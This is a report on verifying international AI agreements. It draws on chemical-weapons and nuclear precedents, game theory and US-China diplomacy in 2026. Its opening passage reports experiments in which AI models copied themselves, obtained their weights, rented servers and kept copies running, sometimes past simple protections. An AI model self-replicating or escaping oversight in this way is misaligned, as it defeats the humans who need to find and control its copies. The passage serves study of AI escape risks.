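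AI models may also acquire a computer virus's ability to spread without a person copying it each time. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, connected to software that let them use a computer, had made working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The models were copying files they could already reach on a machine without serious security, so the experiment tested only the easiest part of an escape.

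The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of self-replication tests called RepliBench in April 2025. The tests check separately whether a model can obtain its own weights, acquire money and computing power, install a copy elsewhere and keep that copy running. The models could often rent a server or copy weights past simple protections, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to more than 50% in 2025.

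These were controlled tests of separate, simplified tasks, so they don't show that a model could complete the whole sequence against an alert defender. Models have improved since then, so the figures may understate what current ones can do. If a model copied itself, no human accomplice would need to know, which would weaken one of the better ways of discovering hidden copies. The model would still need chips to run on, and identity checks at companies that rent out chips were among the obstacles the tested models handled worst.

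## Getting inspection accepted and answering violations

The United States rejected inspections of biological laboratories in 2001 partly to protect its companies' secrets. Chemical manufacturers and armed forces also worried about their secrets in the 1980s, but governments still agreed to let foreign inspectors into factories and military bases. An AI agreement would have to overcome the same worry, and its members would need a way to answer violations.

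### How the chemical negotiators won acceptance

Chemical companies helped write the rules that would bind them. American, European and Japanese trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s. In September 1989 officials from more than 60 countries met industry representatives in Canberra, where the companies publicly supported a ban. They had little business to lose, since they did not sell nerve agents, and supporting the ban helped their reputation after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western suppliers. Later they also had sales to protect, because if the United States had stayed out of the Convention, members could no longer have traded Schedule 2 chemicals with it. The American trade association put the possible loss at about $600 million a year.

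Governments also tried out the inspections before agreeing to them. From 1988 they ran dozens of trials on their own territory, including one at an Akzo chemical plant in West Virginia in February 1989. Britain practised short-notice inspections at its military sites and found that inspectors could usually answer their question while the host protected unrelated secrets. In 1984 the United States had proposed challenge inspections with no right of refusal. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, US agencies grew uneasy, and the managed access rules were the compromise.

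A host can put away documents as well as cover equipment and restrict the analysis of samples. At a site with many buildings, it can offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a certain number of buildings and the host can't know in advance which ones. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, the OPCW classifies what it learns by how much damage a leak would do, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. A special commission settles disputes over leaks. A state can also reject individual inspectors when it first receives their names.

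Generals had also come to doubt that chemical weapons were worth keeping. Masks and suits protect trained troops fairly well, the wind can carry gas back to the attacker, and by 1991 the major powers had precise conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. Iraq had used gas to terrible effect against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, but the states with the largest chemical stockpiles had the least need for them. In May 1991, after the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up even retaliatory use of chemical weapons once the treaty was in force. He also dropped a demand to keep 2% of the American stockpile until every state with a chemical weapons capability had joined.

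AI developers could help to design inspections as chemical companies did, and trial inspections would suit data centres well. The other two conditions are much less favourable. The Convention bans a product that chemical companies did not sell, whereas an AI agreement would restrict the main product of the companies whose help it needs. Nor does any general regard advanced AI as obsolete. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* describes how rivalry between companies, and between countries, prevents them from slowing down. Even so, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for international cooperation at the United Nations in September 2026, though President Trump rejected it in his own speech there.

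### What the United States held back

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force, and attached 28 conditions. In October 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty, which kept several limits on inspectors:

- The President may refuse any inspection that he thinks could threaten national security.
- Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not leave the country for analysis.
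- Companies need not report mixtures that contain only low concentrations of Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals.
- If a site's owner does not consent, officials must obtain a search warrant, and for a challenge inspection they must show a judge probable cause.

The treaty contains no such national security exception. Critics warned that other states would copy the exception and that Washington would find it hard to complain. The rule on samples matters less than it may seem because some OPCW-approved laboratories are American, but an accuser might not believe a result from the accused state's own laboratory. Inspections of American industry began only in 2000, years after inspectors had started visiting European companies.

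Congress would probably want similar limits in an agreement on AI. A presidential veto over inspections would do more damage to such an agreement, because the data centres that serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the places a rival would most want to inspect.

### What members can do about a violation

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the response to a violation can escalate through four stages:

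1. The Executive Council asks the state to put matters right by a certain date.
2. If it does not, all the members, meeting as the Conference, can restrict or suspend its rights, such as voting and holding office in the OPCW.
3. If the conduct could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as cutting off trade in certain goods.
4. In especially grave cases, the Conference or the Council can refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

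Only the Security Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every state, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision. In 2013, when Syria joined the Convention, the Council resolved to impose measures if Syria broke its promises, but doing so would have required a second vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. That autumn Russia blocked renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying the attackers, and the team closed.

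Other members then worked around the vetoes. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers, which led to its 2020 findings against Syrian forces. They suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. In November 2023 the Conference recommended collective measures for the first time, asking members to stop certain exports of chemicals and equipment to Syria. The same month, Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. These steps preserved a record of Syria's guilt and made it harder for the government to replace equipment, but they did not make Assad's government give up its hidden weapons.

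States can also act on their own. After the Salisbury poisoning, more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions under a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons. These measures hurt Russia but evidently did not end its interest in Novichok agents.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with the veto more cleverly. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed that this was legal.

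An AI agreement could copy this arrangement for smaller countries. It would work poorly against the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and could withstand sanctions. If either one violated the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. That threat is believable because each would probably want to carry it out, but doing so would end the agreement. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) therefore recommends agreeing in advance on graduated consequences, such as more intrusive inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets.

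### Access that shows compliance also exposes secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in 2020 why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. In their account, a state will sign an agreement only if it can see enough of its rival to know that the rival is complying. But the same access may reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. For some weapons, one side needs more access than the other can safely give, so no agreement is possible even if both would prefer one.

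Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows that inspections can be used for spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, but it had also been hiding weapons programmes from them, so both sides had good reason for distrust.

A data centre poses the same difficulty. Daley points out that inspectors who want to confirm the size of a training run may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, what they are used for and what traffic passes between them. The answers could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that shows each side that the other is complying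 while both keep their most important secrets. It adds that a method suitable for road traffic statistics might be unusable for state secrets.

Daley accepts that better instruments can let inspectors learn more while intruding less, as supporters of new verification technology hope, but warns that they can also make agreement harder. Software that detects a prohibited training run from a data centre's reports can also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its chips fail. A host also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

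An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the two sides are negotiating how many detailed records a data centre hands over each month.

| | Fewest records the inspecting state needs | Most records the host will give | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's analysis | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Better analysis | 20 | 15 | No |
| Better analysis, with a trusted filter | 20 | 50 | Yes |

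Better analysis halves the number of records the inspecting state needs. But each record also reveals much more, so the host offers only a quarter as many as before. Daley thinks the problem can then become a cycle. The host restricts access, which leaves doubt. Domestic opponents of the treaty cite that doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more worried about spying.

Daley's main remedy, which corresponds to the last row of the table, is monitoring equipment that separates the compliance result from all other information and lets the host check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have begun to test privacy-preserving checks, which are a start, but he considers it unproven that such a filter would work against a hostile state.

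His argument is persuasive as a warning, but it does not show that better monitoring usually makes agreement harder. That depends on which of the two numbers falls faster, and nobody has measured either for AI. In the chemical case, a technical improvement clearly helped, because the restricted mode of the inspectors' instrument gives them their answer without revealing the plant's recipe.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

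Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have used two variables to study which technologies are hardest to reach agreement on. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets a close look exposes. Agreement is least likely when military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and the technology is deeply integrated.

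Daley recounts two of their examples. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else, so satellites can count them. Fermenters also serve civilian industry, and the buildings around them may be full of commercial secrets. Applied to the goods discussed so far, the two variables give roughly this picture:

| | Can inspectors recognise military use? | Integration into civilian life |
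|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents and filled shells | Usually, by analysing a sample | Very low |
| Chemical precursors | Often, from amounts and records | High |
| Pathogens | Rarely, because vaccine research uses the same strains and equipment | High |
| AI chips | Rarely, from the hardware alone | High and rising |
| Model weights | Rarely, because one file serves both purposes | High and rising |

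The Chemical Weapons Convention covers goods from both ends of the range, and its inspections are toughest where weapons are easiest to recognise. Under this scheme, chips and weights look as unpromising as pathogens. Daley is slightly more hopeful about chips, placing large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology because they are visible industrial installations with a concentrated supply chain.

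The wording of a rule can also make a technology easier to inspect. If an agreement banned only military training runs, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each run. They would only have to measure its size if the agreement instead required states to declare every run above a certain size. Inspectors can also count chips but not copies of a file, and neither variable captures this difference. Weights should therefore rank below chips on any list of what inspectors could control, even though the two look alike in the table.

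### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each figure was a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept and, as Daley notes, did not come from a scientific calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that governments signed that year left underground tests legal.

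Opponents of a test ban also pointed out that a cheating state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but its importance depended on whether a state could dig such a cavity in secret and contain the radioactive gases, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, for instance about how an agreement should treat a training run split among several companies. Some objections would expose real flaws, while others would be attempts to block the treaty.

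Panda and McKeon, the two nuclear specialists, write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, though technology also limited it. They advise governments to avoid worst-case thinking. A government that treats every undetectable violation as certain will never find a treaty good enough. It may then spend heavily to prepare for a threat that does not exist, and its rival may do the same.

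American officials had a more modest standard for the missile treaties of the 1980s. The negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The standard allowed small violations to go undetected. It would suit AI chips, because losing a dozen matters much less than losing 20,000. The standard is harder to apply to model weights, because a single missing copy of a dangerous model may be significant.

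Panda and McKeon also want the technical work to start before the politics look promising. They propose an exchange between experts on verification. A good precedent is the 1988 exchange in which American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured a nuclear explosion at each with their own instruments. An earlier international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that governments later wrote into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley cites that group too, but thinks two decades is too long for AI and recommends short rounds of joint testing instead. He proposes that a panel trusted by both sides look for ways to cheat and publish its conclusions without revealing the methods.

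### Whether rivals would agree at all

None of these techniques helps unless both sides want restraint. The law scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Other users of game theory reach gloomier results, and a small example shows why. The numbers are invented and stand for how much each outcome is worth to each state:

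| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing (5 instead of 3 if B holds back, 1 instead of 0 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that if either state races, the risk of catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 3. Each state then does best by doing what the other does. If B holds back, A gets 5 − 3 = 2 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 − 3 = −2 by racing and 0 − 3 = −3 by holding back.

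This second game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that AI competition is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from the prisoner's dilemma and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control.

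The two camps therefore disagree more about facts than logic. Restraint is rational if leaders believe that a race endangers their own country and that the rival believes it too, but not if they expect to win safely. A state with a comfortable lead has less reason to agree to a truce. Lawfare adds that a close race strengthens the case for one, because both powers can then expect to reach the same capabilities at about the same time and keep the balance between them.

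*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager, gives a historical reason to doubt that major powers would accept limits on advanced AI. It finds no clear example of such powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The chemical ban fits this pattern, since the states that gave up gas kept conventional and nuclear weapons. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute. Supporters might answer that an agreement could leave existing models in use and stop only the next, more dangerous ones. The existing models would then be a partial substitute, though a weaker one each time a rival outside the agreement improved its own.

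Lewis doubts that the will for an agreement exists. In his view, an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, a shared belief that governments must act on it, and few participants. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave Soviet and American leaders the first two, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. He thinks that China believes it can manage the risks without pausing development, and that it might join talks in order to slow the United States down. He writes that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

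Chinese commentators have the opposite suspicion. An October opinion article in Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to lock in its technological lead. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, so its view is not independent. Despite its warning, the article accepts the principle of reciprocal constraints and suggests starting with incident reports and tests of whether AI agents exceed their permissions. Lewis wrote in August, before the two governments agreed to hold regular talks. Those talks weaken his claim that China is unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, but they have not yet tested his doubts about binding limits.

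States also need to know what their own companies are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a model in which each government first decides how closely to supervise its AI industry and then repeatedly chooses to comply, race openly or cheat. A government that can't monitor its own industry can't prove that it is complying, even if it wants to. RAND therefore recommends treating chip registries, licences and audits as part of national security. It also suggests helping a rival build such oversight, because whether restraint is possible depends on the side that finds transparency more burdensome.

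### Detecting a violation before the copy exists

Inspectors who find hidden chemical weapons late can still remove them. The bombs that Syria hid from 2013 were still there in 2026, and the OPCW could verify their destruction. Inspectors have much less time to catch a violation involving an AI model. If they discover a prohibited training run under way, the parties can demand that it stop. Once the developer has copied the finished weights elsewhere, the other parties can punish the violation but probably can't undo it. Daley writes that discovering a violation this late provides information but no warning.

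Take the 130-day training run on 20,000 chips from the earlier examples. Suppose analysts notice the unexplained power use after 30 days, the accused state takes the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation, and inspectors then need five days to get inside:

30 + 10 + 5 = 45 days, which leaves 85 days before the run ends.

If the computation needed for training fell threefold each year, those chips would need less than five days after three years. The developer could finish before inspectors entered the site, even if the analysts noticed immediately and nobody asked for an explanation. An AI agreement would therefore need continuous monitoring during training, or limits on how many chips anyone can connect without supervision.

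Late detection also weakens the threat of punishment. Return to the prisoner's dilemma table and treat its numbers as yearly gains. A state that cheats gets 5 a year until the other side notices, and 1 a year after that, when both are racing. If T is the number of years that the competition will last and d is the number of years before detection:

Complying: 3T. Cheating: 5d + (T − d) = T + 4d.

Cheating is worthwhile only if d is more than half of T. Detection within five years is enough to deter it when ten years remain, but detection has to come within six months when one year remains. RAND's researchers reach the same general conclusion with a fuller model, in which verification becomes less of a deterrent as states come to believe that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) is near, because too little time remains for punishment.

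The formula assumes that a cheating state loses its advantage when the other side finds out, but a state that keeps a copy of the forbidden model may not. If the model is still worth 2 per year after detection, the cheating state gets 1 + 2 = 3 per year, the same as an honest state, and keeps its earlier gains. Even immediate detection after the copy is made would then not be enough, and the penalty would have to be larger. RAND suggests agreeing in advance on rules that tie a state's position after such AI arrives to how it behaved before. For example, a state caught cheating might lose a share of the benefits that others had promised it. It is doubtful that anyone could enforce this against the owner of the most powerful AI.

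### Diplomacy in December 2026

The US government has long opposed international control of AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025, while China supported multilateral oversight. The two governments nevertheless held their first AI dialogue a year later, in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set it up.

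After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Bessent said before the leaders' next meeting that the two sides would share testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

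Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on renting chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

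Bessent's one point of substance was that both leaders want a person involved before any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. An inspector would find such a promise very hard to check, because a person who approves every machine recommendation within seconds would formally satisfy it.

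As far as public reports show, the dialogue had not held a separate session by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The US and Chinese armed forces had held talks in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, but progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents was slow.

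War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the US-China AI talks as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They do not limit anyone's AI or include verification or enforcement. The Indian Express considers incident reports and crisis communication the most feasible cooperation, because neither government wants an accident or a misattributed cyberattack to start a conflict. The American think tank IFP recommends using the talks to develop joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare verification measures.

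Within the United States, the main new commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It could still accustom companies to outside scrutiny, as the trial inspections did for chemical plants. But the auditors would answer to the companies and their government, and China would have no access to their findings.
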